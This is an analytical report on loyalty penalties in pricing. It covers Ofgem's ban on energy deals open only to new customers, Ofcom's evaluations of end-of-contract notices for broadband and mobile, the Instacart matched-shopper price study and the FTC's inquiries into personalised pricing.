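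From 2009 to 2014, the large suppliers earned profits before interest and tax of 3.5% of revenue. The CMA considered 1.25% normal for an efficient supplier. The consultancy Brattle questioned that benchmark in *Inactive customers and unilateral market power* (2017), saying that regulators in Britain and elsewhere had approved much higher margins.

These objections make £1.4 billion a poor estimate of what suppliers gained from inactive customers. The CMA would reply that weak competition for those customers allows inefficient suppliers to survive, so the inefficiency is part of the harm. Whichever side is right, published prices showed a gap between default tariffs and cheaper deals.

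### The cap on default tariffs

The CMA capped prices for about 4 million households with prepayment meters from April 2017. It rejected a cap on all default tariffs because it thought that controlling prices for most customers would weaken competition. It preferred to encourage switching, as Ofcom later did in broadband with end-of-contract notices. Martin Cave, a member of the CMA's panel, dissented, arguing that efforts to get customers to switch were untested and slow. He wanted a wider cap for about two years.

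Ofgem, the energy regulator, was also reluctant to impose a wider cap, which it said would redistribute money between customers and was therefore a matter for Parliament. In February 2018 the government introduced a bill to make Ofgem impose such a cap, citing the £1.4 billion estimate. The bill had support from all the main parties.

The cap limits default tariffs to roughly what an efficient supplier would need to charge, including a small profit. Unlike the British insurance rule, it limits the price itself and allows any gap between old and new customers' prices below that limit. Fixed deals are outside the cap, so a supplier can still sell a cheaper one, but it cannot pay for the discount by raising its default tariff above the cap.

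### Why Ofgem banned deals for new customers only

The cap created a risk for suppliers when wholesale prices moved sharply, as they did during the gas crisis that began in 2021. Suppliers buy energy in advance for their default customers, in line with the formula behind the cap. Suppose a supplier has paid £1,000 for a household's energy and the wholesale price then falls to £700. A rival that buys at the new price can offer a much cheaper deal, and if the household switches, the first supplier has to resell the energy at a £300 loss.

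Ofgem feared that such losses would bankrupt suppliers, so it introduced two temporary measures on 14 April 2022. The market stabilisation charge required a supplier that gained a customer to compensate the previous supplier for part of its loss. The second measure banned acquisition-only tariffs, which are deals open only to customers joining from another supplier. Suppliers must now make any deal they offer new customers available to existing ones.

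The ban makes discounts more expensive for suppliers that already have many customers. Suppose a supplier with 100,000 customers could win another 10,000 by cutting its price by £100, and would earn £50 on each, or £500,000 in total. If a fifth of its existing customers also took the deal, it would lose £2 million in revenue. A new supplier with 1,000 customers would lose £20,000, so it could still afford the discount.

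The ban gives existing customers the right to a deal, but they have to ask for it, and those who don't stay on the default tariff. By contrast, the British ceiling on insurance renewal prices lowers the price even for customers who do nothing.

Ofgem also granted an exemption that lets suppliers offer cheaper fixed deals to existing customers only. It reasoned that keeping a customer can cost less than winning one, and that people who cannot switch supplier may benefit. These deals often do not appear on comparison websites, so published tariffs no longer show everything that suppliers charge. Ofgem later acknowledged that it had not fully anticipated that customers would feel locked out of other suppliers' best deals.

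### Ofgem's case for ending the ban

By early 2024 wholesale prices had fallen, and Ofgem let the stabilisation charge expire at the end of March. In May it proposed to end the ban six months early, on 1 October. Ofgem's *Statutory Consultation on the Future of the Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (“BAT”)* (2024) concluded that keeping the ban was "likely to result in net costs to consumers through increased prices".

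This conclusion came from a model of what would happen after a sudden fall in wholesale prices of 15%, 25% or 35%. For each scenario, Ofgem calculated:

net benefit of ending the ban = customers' savings − suppliers' losses on energy bought in advance

To estimate how many people would switch, it used data on prices and switching between pairs of suppliers from 2017 to 2023. Each £10 difference in price was associated with 3% to 3.8% more switches, so widening the gap by £50 would increase switching by roughly 15% to 19%.

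Ofgem modelled four scenarios for how suppliers would behave. In three of them, ending the ban led at least some suppliers to make more competitive offers, and customers gained more than suppliers lost. In the fourth, the ban led every supplier to give its best deals to both new and existing customers, so keeping the ban was better. Ofgem thought this scenario implausible because suppliers had not, on average, behaved that way since competition resumed in summer 2023.

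The model cannot show that the ban raised prices, because the direction of each result depends largely on how Ofgem assumed suppliers would respond. Ofgem intended the results for comparing scenarios, not for estimating effects in pounds. It also did not explicitly model suppliers raising existing customers' prices to fund discounts for new ones, the outcome supporters of the ban feared most. Such increases would affect who paid, but Ofgem argued that they would leave the net benefit unchanged because customers' loss would be suppliers' gain.

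Ofgem also found that inactive customers had not been paying noticeably less since 2022, and that people who had switched before the crisis were still the most likely to change tariff. In 2023 they were more than six times as likely to take a new deal from their own supplier as people who had not switched before the crisis. The same people seemed to be using suppliers' best deals, even though the ban had opened those deals to everyone.

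### The reversal and the yearly extensions

Nine of the ten suppliers that responded wanted to keep the ban, as did all four consumer groups. All five intermediaries, including comparison sites, wanted it to end. Suppliers and intermediaries both had a commercial interest, since established suppliers gain when customers stay and comparison sites gain when customers switch.

In July 2024 Ofgem changed its mind. Its *Decision on the Future of the Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (BAT)* (2024) states that the core of its quantitative analysis had not changed, but Ofgem now gave more weight to the risk that people would lose trust in a market where only the most active switchers got the best prices. It also wanted to observe the ban for longer without the stabilisation charge.

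| Date of decision | Ban to last until |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | September 2022 |
| August 2022 | March 2023 |
| February 2023 | March 2024 |
| February 2024 | March 2025, with a plan to end it sooner |
| July 2024 | March 2025, dropping that plan |
| November 2024 | March 2026 |
| November 2025 | March 2027 |
| November 2026 | At least March 2028 |

In *Future of the Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (BAT) beyond March 2025* (2024), Ofgem called the November 2024 extension "finely balanced" and made renewal the default until it decides whether the ban should be permanent. It has since said that it would change course only on compelling evidence that keeping the ban was actively damaging the market. This reverses the burden of proof from May 2024, when Ofgem wanted a compelling reason to keep the ban.

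Ofgem published its latest proposal, *Renewal of Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs (BAT) after March 2027*, in August 2026. On 10 November, it confirmed that the ban and the exemption would stay until at least 31 March 2028.

### The evidence for keeping it

In an Ofgem survey in early 2026, 70% of people said that suppliers' best deals should be open to existing customers, even if this meant smaller discounts overall. Only 22% thought that people who shop around should get the cheapest deals even if existing customers paid more. In an earlier Which? survey, reported in the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Ofgem called on to keep the ban on energy acquisition tariffs*, 78% considered it unfair to offer deals only to new customers, even if they might benefit themselves. These answers are good evidence of what people consider fair, but not of how much the ban costs, and Ofgem did not tell respondents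 how much smaller the discounts might be.

Switching within a supplier has also grown. In the 2026 survey, 17% of people had changed tariff with their existing supplier in the previous six months, over three times as many as had moved to a new one. Between late 2022 and early 2024, it was twice as many. The ban and its exemption may have contributed, but fixed deals also became widely available again after the crisis, and the share of customers on them rose from about 9% in July 2023 to 34% in June 2026.

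The strongest argument for the ban is that some customers in debt cannot switch supplier. Suppliers can block a switch if a customer has owed money for more than 28 days, or owes more than £500 per fuel on a prepayment meter. Customers who are blocked can only choose from their own supplier's deals. Among people who said they were constantly struggling to pay their energy bills, 24% had recently changed tariff with the same supplier, compared with 17% of everyone surveyed. Household energy debts more than three months old reached a record £4.79 billion in early 2026. Citizens Advice's *Response to Ofgem’s consultation on the renewal of Ban on Acquisition-only Tariffs* also cited customers in debt when it supported the previous extension.

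The ban does much less for people on default tariffs. Ofgem acknowledges that the price cap already protects them, because most default tariffs are at or just below the cap, so suppliers could not raise these tariffs much to fund discounts. The people with most to lose from ending the ban are those who would choose a new fixed deal but would not, or could not, change supplier. Ofgem says that since 2022 fixed deals for existing customers have become better value relative to those on the open market, but in May 2024 it had seen no particular benefit for loyal customers.

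### The case that active customers pay for it

Comparison sites argue that the ban protects suppliers from competition. When Ofgem kept the ban, Uswitch's director of regulation, Richard Neudegg, said that it had done nothing for consumers except "artificially raise prices". He argued that suppliers would have more reason to reward existing customers if rivals could tempt those customers away, and that without good deals for newcomers there would be no good deals at all. Martin Lewis, founder of the consumer advice website MoneySavingExpert, had also wanted the ban to end. In the site's *Plans to end ban on acquisition-only energy tariffs "better late than never"* (2024), he called for anything that would stimulate competition and bring prices down.

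Which? replied that switchers' gains would very likely come at the expense of people who stayed. But Ofgem accepts part of the comparison sites' case. In its August 2026 consultation, it says the ban probably reduces both the range of cheaper deals for active customers and the number of people who change supplier.

An earlier rule gives some reason to worry about such side effects. In 2009 Ofgem stopped suppliers from charging different prices in different regions unless costs justified it. The gap between default tariffs and suppliers' direct costs then widened, which the CMA considered consistent with weaker competition. The timing does not prove that the rule caused this, and suppliers stopped selling door to door soon afterwards, which may also have weakened competition.

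### Why the effect on prices is hard to isolate

Ofgem said in 2024 that it could not directly observe the ban's separate effect on competition. The ban began on the same day as the stabilisation charge, which also discouraged suppliers from undercutting each other. Few fixed deals were on sale at the time, and many of the small suppliers that had competed hardest had already failed. Stricter rules on suppliers' finances followed in March 2025. In its 2026 consultation, Ofgem says the ban likely affected active customers' prices but does not estimate by how much.

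A simple comparison over time is weak evidence of how the ban affected service quality. In May 2024 Ofgem reported that complaints had worsened at seven of nine suppliers since the ban began, and saw no sign that suppliers were competing on service instead of price. By 2026 customer satisfaction was at its highest since the survey began in 2018, and Ofgem suggested that the ban might have helped. The recovery from the crisis could explain both trends.

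A better test would resemble the FCA's evaluation of the insurance ban, which compared groups of policies by how heavily firms had price-walked them. An energy test could compare large suppliers, for which the ban makes discounts expensive, with new suppliers that have few existing customers. If the ban raises prices, the large suppliers' cheapest deals should have become more expensive relative to the new suppliers' deals after April 2022. The stabilisation charge would distort this comparison until March 2024, because suppliers paid it when they gained customers.

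The period since then is more useful, but it may not last. Conflict in the Middle East pushed up wholesale prices in 2026, and Ofgem's *Market Stabilisation Charge activation* proposes to bring the charge back. A study would also need the prices of deals offered only to existing customers, which suppliers would have to provide. Without them, it could measure what newcomers lose from the ban but would miss some of what loyal customers gain.

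## British broadband and mobile: warning customers and measuring the effect

Ofgem banned energy deals that were open only to new customers, but Ofcom let broadband and mobile companies keep such deals. Since February 2020, Ofcom has required these companies to warn customers whose contracts are ending. Contracts usually have a minimum term of 12 to 24 months. After that, customers are out of contract and can leave without a fee, but broadband customers who stay usually pay a higher price.

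### Why Ofcom chose information

Ofcom set out its reasoning in *Helping consumers get better deals* (2019), a review of over 20 million broadband customers' records. It found that 41% of customers were out of contract. They typically paid £9 to £10 a month more than the same provider's new customers, and £8 to £9 more than existing customers who had signed a new contract with the same provider. A third of this last group paid less than the average new customer.

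Ofcom rejected the term "loyalty penalty" because people could stay with their provider and still get a good price. In its *Fairness for customers progress update* (2019), it called the problem "the cost of confusion among customers". Many people lacked the confidence to negotiate or did not know whether they were in contract. But insurance customers who haggled could often get a lower price too, so broadband is not a special case in this respect.

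The law also limited Ofcom, which could cap a provider's prices only if that provider had significant market power, with a few narrow exceptions. The CMA had asked it to consider caps for vulnerable customers, and Citizens Advice later urged the government to make sure Ofcom had the powers to take stronger measures. Ofcom said it did not need caps for the time being. It expected companies' voluntary promises to work faster than caps, and worried that caps would give people less reason to shop around. It also wanted companies to keep using discounts to persuade people to move to faster networks, because companies need customers on those networks to justify the cost of building them.

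Providers must send each customer an end-of-contract notice between 10 and 40 days before the minimum term ends. The notice gives the end date, any change in price, the provider's best deals (including those for new customers only) and instructions for leaving. Providers must also send a best-tariff notice at least once a year to customers who remain out of contract. Neither notice has to list rivals' prices.

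### What companies promised

Ofcom doubted that notices would be enough for everyone, so it also negotiated price cuts that customers would get without asking. In mobile, the problem was contracts that combine a phone and airtime in one monthly price. Around 1.4 million people had finished the minimum term, and so had typically paid for the phone, but were still paying the full price. This was about £11 a month more than a similar SIM-only deal, which covers airtime alone.

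Every major mobile company except Three agreed to cut these prices, according to Ofcom's *Helping customers get better deals* (2021). O2 and Virgin Mobile moved customers to the equivalent airtime price. EE took 10% off and Vodafone took £5 off, but both only after three months, so many customers would still overpay. The total overpayment fell from £182 million a year in 2018 to £83 million in 2020. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because combined contracts were becoming less popular.

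The six largest broadband providers promised to help vulnerable customers who were out of contract. Plusnet and TalkTalk said they would give new-customer prices to those who did not respond. Virgin Media promised only the best price available to each customer, which was usually its advertised out-of-contract price.

Ofcom reported that the extra amount vulnerable customers paid had fallen from £4.40 to £2.30 a month between 2019 and 2020. But this excludes people whom providers had recorded as vulnerable because of their age or finances, which leaves just 1.6% of broadband customers. Among all customers recorded as vulnerable, about 20% of the total, the extra rose from £3.90 to £4.20. The figures show that most providers had aimed their promises at a small group, but they don't capture the full impact of those promises, some of which had not yet taken effect.

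### Fewer people out of contract, but a wider gap

Between September 2019 and September 2020, the share of broadband customers who were out of contract fell from 40% to 35%, or from 8.7 million to 7.4 million people. Over the same year, the average amount they overpaid rose from £4.70 to £5.10 a month.

These amounts are smaller than the £9 to £10 in the 2019 review because Ofcom now compared out-of-contract prices with the average price the same provider charged all its customers for a similar service. Ofcom (2020) explained that if many people moved to cheaper deals, they would probably pay closer to this average than to the current cheapest price. Using the average allows for the waterbed effect, but it also means the gap can grow even when nobody's price has gone up.

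Suppose a provider has 20 customers. Eight are out of contract and pay £38 a month, and twelve are in contract and pay £30. The average is £33.20, so the eight pay £4.80 more than average. If one of them re-contracts at £30, the average falls to £32.80 and the remaining seven pay £5.20 more than average. The gap has grown by 40p, as it did in Ofcom's data, although one customer is better off and nobody is worse off. Ofcom also attributed part of the real increase to lower prices for new customers.

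The total overpayment fell from £485 million to £451 million a year. In July 2020 Ofcom had estimated that companies' price changes since its review began could eventually save out-of-contract customers over £270 million a year.

The gap narrowed at BT, which had limited how far prices could rise when a contract ended, and at TalkTalk, which had opened its new-customer prices to existing customers. It widened from £4.30 to £6.10 at Virgin Media, the only major provider that still kept its deepest discounts for new customers. At Virgin Media, 52% of customers were out of contract.

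Customers also became more likely to re-contract or switch when their contracts ended. Among those whose contracts ended in July 2019, 47% did so within about three months before or after the end date, compared with 62% of those whose contracts ended in September 2020. But among people who had been out of contract all along, most of whom had received no notice, the share who re-contracted or switched within 90 days also rose, from 10% to 17%. Something other than the notices was clearly affecting customers in 2020, so Ofcom needed a better test.

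### How the 2022 evaluation worked

In *End-of-contract notifications* (2022), Ofcom used regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just either side of the cut-off for receiving a treatment. Customers whose contracts ended shortly before the notices began should resemble those whose contracts ended shortly afterwards, because both groups had usually signed up a year or two earlier without knowing about the rule. If the second group is much more likely to re-contract, the notices are probably the reason.

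Few contracts end on any one day, so Ofcom used about 3.1 million contracts that ended up to 90 days either side of the cut-off. For each provider, it fitted one curve to the contracts that ended before the cut-off and another to those that ended after it, then measured the gap between the curves where they meet. The equation is:

re-contracted = α + β × notice + f(days from cut-off) + error

"Re-contracted" equals 1 if the customer signed a new contract with the same provider between 40 days before and 30 days after the term ended, and 0 otherwise. "Notice" equals 1 for contracts that ended on or after the cut-off. The curve, f, accounts for gradual trends, so β measures the sudden jump at the cut-off. At Plusnet, the curve before the cut-off ends at about 38% and the curve after it starts at about 51%, so β is 13 percentage points.

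The rule took effect on 15 February 2020, but providers could send notices up to 40 days before a contract ended. Only customers whose contracts ended from 26 March onwards were certain to get one, so Ofcom used that date as the cut-off for most providers. For Virgin Media it used 15 February, because the company had sent notices to everyone whose contract ended from then on. As a check, Ofcom repeated the analysis with contracts that ended within 60 days of the cut-off.

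| Provider | Re-contracting, 90 days | Re-contracting, 60 days | Monthly price, 90 days | Monthly price, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plusnet | +13 points | +16 points | no clear effect | +£7.92 |
| BT | +10 points | +17 points | +£2.45 | −£1.55 |
| Virgin Media | +10 points | +8 points | −£7.74 | −£3.37 (weak evidence) |
| EE | +10 points | +8 points | no clear effect | −£5.46 |
| Sky | +8 points | +10 points | −£9.26 | −£3.25 |
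| TalkTalk | +3 points | +2 points | +£7.81 | +£12.94 |

EE's figures do not measure the effect of the notices. Its graph showed no jump on 26 March but did show one several weeks earlier, so Ofcom moved the cut-off to 3 February. EE explained that it had written to all customers about a price rise and included contract offers. This suggests a message with an offer can prompt people to act. But choosing a cut-off because the data jump there makes the result look more certain than it is.

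Ofcom also left out people who switched provider, because it did not know exactly when they had left. This could exaggerate the effect of the notices. Suppose 30 of 100 customers re-contract without notices, 20 switch and 50 do nothing. The re-contracting rate excluding switchers is 30 out of 80, or 38%. If notices persuade 10 of the switchers to stay and re-contract, the rate becomes 40 out of 90, or 44%, although the same 50 people still do nothing. Ofcom thought this unlikely to explain its results because re-contracting and switching combined had risen in 2020.

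### Could the lockdown explain the jump?

The cut-off for BT, Plusnet, Sky and TalkTalk falls on the date Ofcom gives for the start of Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown. The lockdown could have raised or lowered re-contracting. People working from home needed reliable broadband, but call centres were short of staff and some providers temporarily stopped sending notices.

The coincidence is less damaging than it looks, because the cut-off is based on when contracts ended, not when customers acted. A customer whose contract ended on 25 March was counted if they re-contracted between 14 February and 24 April. For a contract that ended on 26 March, the period started and ended one day later. The lockdown covered almost the same part of both periods, so it should not have caused a sudden difference at the cut-off. Its effect should have built up gradually, from contracts that ended in late February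 to those that ended in early May.

However, the method works only if the fitted curves match that build-up. Re-contracting dipped around the cut-off at some providers, and a simple curve that fits the dip badly can create a false jump or hide a real one. BT's estimate is especially uncertain, since using the shorter period raises it from 10 to 17 points.

In the other checks in the evaluation's annex, Ofcom found no jump at the cut-off in the number of contracts ending or in their advertised speeds. This is good evidence that the customers on each side were alike, but it cannot rule out the effects of a lockdown on both groups. Ofcom accepts that home working may have caused some of the increase. It could also have run the same analysis around dates when no rule changed, to see how often the method finds a jump where there should be none.

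Virgin Media provides the best evidence that the notices worked. Customers whose contracts ended around 15 February had until mid-March to re-contract, before the lockdown began. Re-contracting still jumped by 8 to 10 points, so the lockdown is unlikely to have caused the jump. Its exact size is uncertain because the curve after the cut-off also depends on contracts that ended during the lockdown.

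### Did people who responded pay less?

Most people who received a notice did not re-contract because of it, so Ofcom used a variant of the method called fuzzy regression discontinuity. This variant roughly divides the jump in the average price by the jump in re-contracting. If notices lead 10 more customers in 100 to re-contract, and the average price across all 100 falls by 50p, Ofcom would attribute the whole fall to those 10 people and estimate that each pays £5 less.

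By this measure, Sky and Virgin Media customers who re-contracted because of a notice saved £8 to £9 a month, while those at BT and TalkTalk paid more. Some people took a faster package when they renewed, so paying more does not necessarily mean they got a worse deal. Ofcom lacked the data to separate upgrades from price rises for the same service.

The estimates are also fragile. BT's estimate switches from an increase to a cut when Ofcom uses 60 days instead of 90. At TalkTalk, re-contracting rose by less than 3 percentage points, so the method multiplies any change in the average price by almost 40. A rise of about 20p in the average price, which could have many causes, would produce the £7.81 estimate.

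Ofcom did not have bills from the spring of 2020, so it used bills from that autumn for most customers. For those who re-contracted late, it assumed their price had not changed when their first contract ended. If the price had gone up, Ofcom underestimated what they could have saved by responding to the notice. Ofcom drew no definite conclusion about prices and treated the rise in re-contracting as the sign that notices were working. But the notices were meant to help people get better deals, and the evaluation does not establish that they did so overall.

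### Weaker results in mobile

Ofcom studied mobile phones in *An ex-post evaluation of mobile annual best tariff notifications* (2024), which also covers end-of-contract notices. It had a better comparison for the yearly notices than it had in broadband, because providers could choose when in the year to send them. People whose contracts had ended on the same day often got their first notice in different months, so in each month Ofcom compared those who had just received one with those still waiting. Both groups were at the same stage of the pandemic, so the pandemic could not explain a difference between them. Ofcom also found that the length, price and data allowance of a contract did not predict when the notice came.

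The yearly notices raised re-contracting by 4.8 percentage points at Three, 2.0 at O2 and 1.3 at Tesco Mobile, with no clear effect at Sky Mobile. Switching rose by 1.5 points or less. These figures cover only the month the notice was sent, so they miss anyone who acted later. On the other hand, O2's effect shrinks to 0.7 points in a different statistical model that also accounts for contract features.

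People with SIM-only deals were the most likely to re-contract in response to the notices, but they had less to gain, since many were not overpaying. Among O2 customers still on combined phone and airtime contracts, who could often save much more, the notices raised switching by 4.6 percentage points.

More active help can have a much larger effect on people who have done nothing for years. Ofcom cited an Ofgem trial with energy customers who had been on default tariffs for over three years. Ofgem arranged a group deal and offered help with switching. Of the customers who received this offer, 22.4% switched, compared with 2.6% of those who did not. Ofcom considered a similar trial in broadband, but noted that broadband packages differ more than energy tariffs and may need new equipment.

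Ofcom again used regression discontinuity to evaluate mobile end-of-contract notices, with the cut-off set at the date each provider began sending them. Re-contracting rose by 11.9 percentage points at Plusnet and 5.3 at Three, but fell by 8.6 at EE and 2.4 at O2. The other five brands showed no clear change. Ofcom suggested that some customers had already received similar information before the cut-off, and that mobile customers had less need of a reminder. In 2019, 70% of people nearing the end of a combined contract were already re-contracting or switching. The lockdown began close to these cut-offs too, and the results were inconsistent across providers, so there is little reason to attribute either the rises or the falls to the notices. The evaluation did not cover prices.

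### The gap in 2026

By February 2026, only 28% of broadband customers were out of contract, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom: Broadband prices drop 6%*. Customers in contract spent £7 to £9 a month less than those out of contract. The closest earlier figure is the £8 to £10 in the 2019 review, which suggests that the gap has shrunk only a little in cash terms, though by more after inflation. This comparison is rough because spending also depends on which package people have. The 2020 figure of £5.10 is not comparable with these because it measured the gap from the average of all customers. In September 2026, Ofcom put the extra cost for out-of-contract customers with bundles at £108 a year, or £9 a month (Martin-Smith, 2026, *Ofcom Says One in Three Are Overpaying*).

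Nobody has shown how much of the fall from 40% to 28% is due to the end-of-contract notices. Ofcom's evaluations cover only the first months of the notices, and people who have since moved to full-fibre broadband will usually have signed a new contract to get it.

Customers can also face price rises during the minimum term, when leaving usually means paying a fee. Many contracts used to link these rises to inflation, so customers couldn't know the future price when they signed up. Since January 2025, providers have had to state any rise in pounds and pence before the customer signs. For 2025, providers announced rises of up to £3.50 a month for broadband and £1.80 for mobile, according to Ofcom's *Pricing trends for communications services in the UK* (2024). A flat rise is a larger percentage increase for customers on cheaper deals. For example, £3.50 adds 14% to a £25 monthly bill and 7%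 to a £50 one.

ISPreview's *Ofcom find 532000 UK homes taking social broadband and mobile tariffs* (2026) reports that Ofcom's first assessment found the rule had made prices clearer. But MoneySavingExpert examined 47,000 tariffs and found that customers seemed to be paying more because of the change, according to ISPreview's *Ofcoms mid contract pricing policy resulted in higher UK broadband prices* (2026). *Smoke, mirrors and megabits*, by Citizens Advice, calls for a complete ban on price rises during a contract. Such rises can also narrow the price gap between customers in and out of contract without saving anyone money.

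Even customers who read the notice and decide to leave may find it hard to do so. In July 2026 Ofcom fined Virgin Media £28 million for making it difficult to cancel (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom Hit Virgin Media UK with £28m Fine for Preventing Contract Cancellations*).

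## Personalised prices online: tests from outside and the new American laws

Ofcom could measure what loyal broadband customers paid because providers had to give it their records. Researchers and journalists who suspect an online shop of personalised pricing can't demand its records. They often have no published tariff to check either, because each customer sees only their own price. They have to pose as customers, or recruit real ones, and compare the prices each one is shown.

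### How to test prices without the firm's data

In a matched-shopper test, several people or accounts ask for the same item at the same time. Prices may change during the day with demand and stock, but those changes affect everybody, so if shoppers see different prices at the same moment, the shop is treating them differently. When the shoppers are real people, the test rarely shows why, because they differ in age, income, device and shopping history all at once.

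Researchers can isolate the cause of a price difference by setting up accounts that are identical except for one trait and comparing their prices. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) mentions a simple version of this test, in which a reporter changed a web browser's location and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost more for customers in San Francisco than for those in Phoenix or the Midwest.

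Comparing a single pair of accounts can mislead, because a shop that tests prices at random may show different prices to two identical accounts. Researchers therefore need many accounts with the trait they are studying and many without it. Tenure is especially hard to fake. A researcher can change a browser's location in seconds, but needs five years to create an account with five yearly renewals and has to pay for the service each time.

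Volunteers can also donate records of prices they have already seen, for example through a browser extension that saves the pages they visit. Some may really have been customers for years. But they shopped at different times and for different things, so researchers have to match similar searches and adjust for other differences between people, as the FCA did with its regression. Any difference the records don't capture could still explain the result.

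None of these methods measures what it costs to serve each customer. That matters little for a box of cereal, which costs a shop the same whoever buys it, but in insurance a price gap found this way could reflect differences in customers' risk.

### The Instacart study

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, sells food from many supermarket chains through one app. In September 2025, Consumer Reports tested its prices with the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five matched-shopper tests with 437 volunteers, each test covering one Safeway or Target store.

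In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, entered the same shop's address and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. For the fifth test, volunteers met in a conference room about a mile from the shop. The results were similar, so differences in location are unlikely to explain the price gaps.

The researchers could use only 193 of the 437 submissions, because many people had missed an item, chosen the wrong size or sent incomplete screenshots. The study is therefore less reliable on how many shoppers get each price than on whether prices differ.

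Of the items tested, 74% had more than one price, and some had five. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost between $3.99 and $4.79. For items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23% above it. The price of a whole basket varied less, because a shopper could get a high price on one item and a low price on another.

| Shop | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
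|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first shop) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second shop) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |

The average gap in the study was about 7%, slightly more than these totals imply. Instacart says a family of four spends $17,424 a year on groceries, and 7% of that is about $1,200. This widely quoted figure is the difference between a family that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. Most shoppers were somewhere in between. In North Canton, 63% saw one of the two lowest totals, and the average total was about 2% above the lowest, or about $350 on the same yearly spending.

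Instacart sometimes varied the apparent discount instead of the price. Every shopper at one Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. In November 2025 the researchers also checked two products at 15 retailers with 88 volunteers and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

Instacart did not deny testing prices. In 2022 it had bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart said ten retailers used the tests, that it assigned customers to prices at random, and that it used no personal or demographic data. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs, and said it had been testing how large that charge should be.

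On 22 December 2025, Instacart said it was ending the program (Fortune, 2025). Retailers would lose access to the Eversight technology behind the tests, and two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*.

### Random experiments or personal prices?

A firm may show two shoppers different prices because it is using data about each of them (personalised pricing) or because it is assigning prices at random to learn how sales respond (a random price experiment). The shoppers cannot tell which is happening, but researchers can look for signs of personalisation by checking whether people with a particular trait tend to see higher prices.

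Groundwork Collaborative and its partners did this with a regression on the price of each item. In symbols, the fullest version is:

price = product + β₁ × sometimes + β₂ × often + age + income + gender + race + error

The product term accounts for differences between items, such as turkey costing more than pasta. "Sometimes" and "often" mark how much people used Instacart. β₂ measures how much more a frequent user would pay for the same item than someone who had never used Instacart. β₂ resembles the tenure coefficients in the FCA's model, although someone can shop often without having been a customer for long.

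The differences by Instacart use, age, income, gender and race were small and not statistically significant. This fits the company's account of a random experiment, but it is weak evidence against a loyalty penalty. The researchers did not ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests, so the estimate for frequent users comes only from the two Target shops. Small tests can also miss modest effects. If basket totals have a standard deviation of $2.50 and a test compares 20 frequent users with 20 other people, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 2.50 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about $0.79. A loyalty penalty smaller than about $1.60, nearly 2% of an $85 basket, would probably not be statistically significant.

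The study therefore shows that Instacart charged different people different prices at the same time, but not that it used their personal data to do so. Instacart could have used data the survey did not cover, such as what people looked at in the app.

Random price experiments can still lead to personalised prices. Like the British insurers that ran price tests, a shop can record who keeps buying at the higher price, estimate how price-sensitive each kind of customer is, and then charge the least sensitive more.

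Discounts can also create a loyalty penalty. Instacart said on its website that retailers and brands could target offers to new or existing customers. It also told the researchers that brands might use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Retailers and brands could continue testing promotions and discounts after Instacart stopped the price tests, according to Mass Market Retailers' *New York moves to curb data-driven pricing practices*.

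### What the Federal Trade Commission learned from documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, can order companies to hand over documents for a study even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight intermediaries, companies that sell pricing tools or advice to other firms. The following January, the FTC (2025) published early findings based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS.

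Some of their tools set prices for a whole group of shops, while others could use one person's browsing and purchases to decide whether to offer them a promotion. The staff give the example of a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers who might stop buying there. If the full price is $20 and the code takes off $5, regular customers pay a third more. This is a loyalty penalty even though the pharmacy has not raised anyone's price.

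Other tools change the order in which products appear. A shop might show its more expensive baby thermometers first to someone it takes to be a new parent. Every customer would pay the same price for the same thermometer, so a matched-shopper test with a fixed basket, like the Instacart study, would find no difference.

These examples show only what the tools could do. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), by the law firm BCLP, points out that the use cases were all hypothetical, and some of the companies denied that customers used their tools to set individual prices. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against publishing so early. He argued in a written dissent that the staff had not yet done the study's main job, which was to identify effects on prices. The FTC then shelved the study, according to Groundwork Collaborative.

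On 28 October 2026 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, began a new inquiry into whether consumer-facing companies charge people different prices because of personal data or other factors, including membership of loyalty programmes. It sent orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (FTC, 2026). James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so replies are due around mid-December.

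Several of the companies have denied the practice. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026) quotes JetBlue as saying that "all customers have access to the same fares". Walmart says it does not use shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices. Target says only that it does not use personal information to *raise* prices, which would not rule out withholding a discount. Regulators could use internal documents to test these statements in a way that outside shoppers cannot, much as American regulators use insurers' filings to examine pricing models.

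### Disclosure rules and bans

Most of the new American rules either require firms to disclose personalised pricing or ban it. New York State started with disclosure, and since 2025 it has required firms that set prices by algorithm using customers' personal data to say so beside the price, with some exemptions. Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice does not show which data the firm used or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

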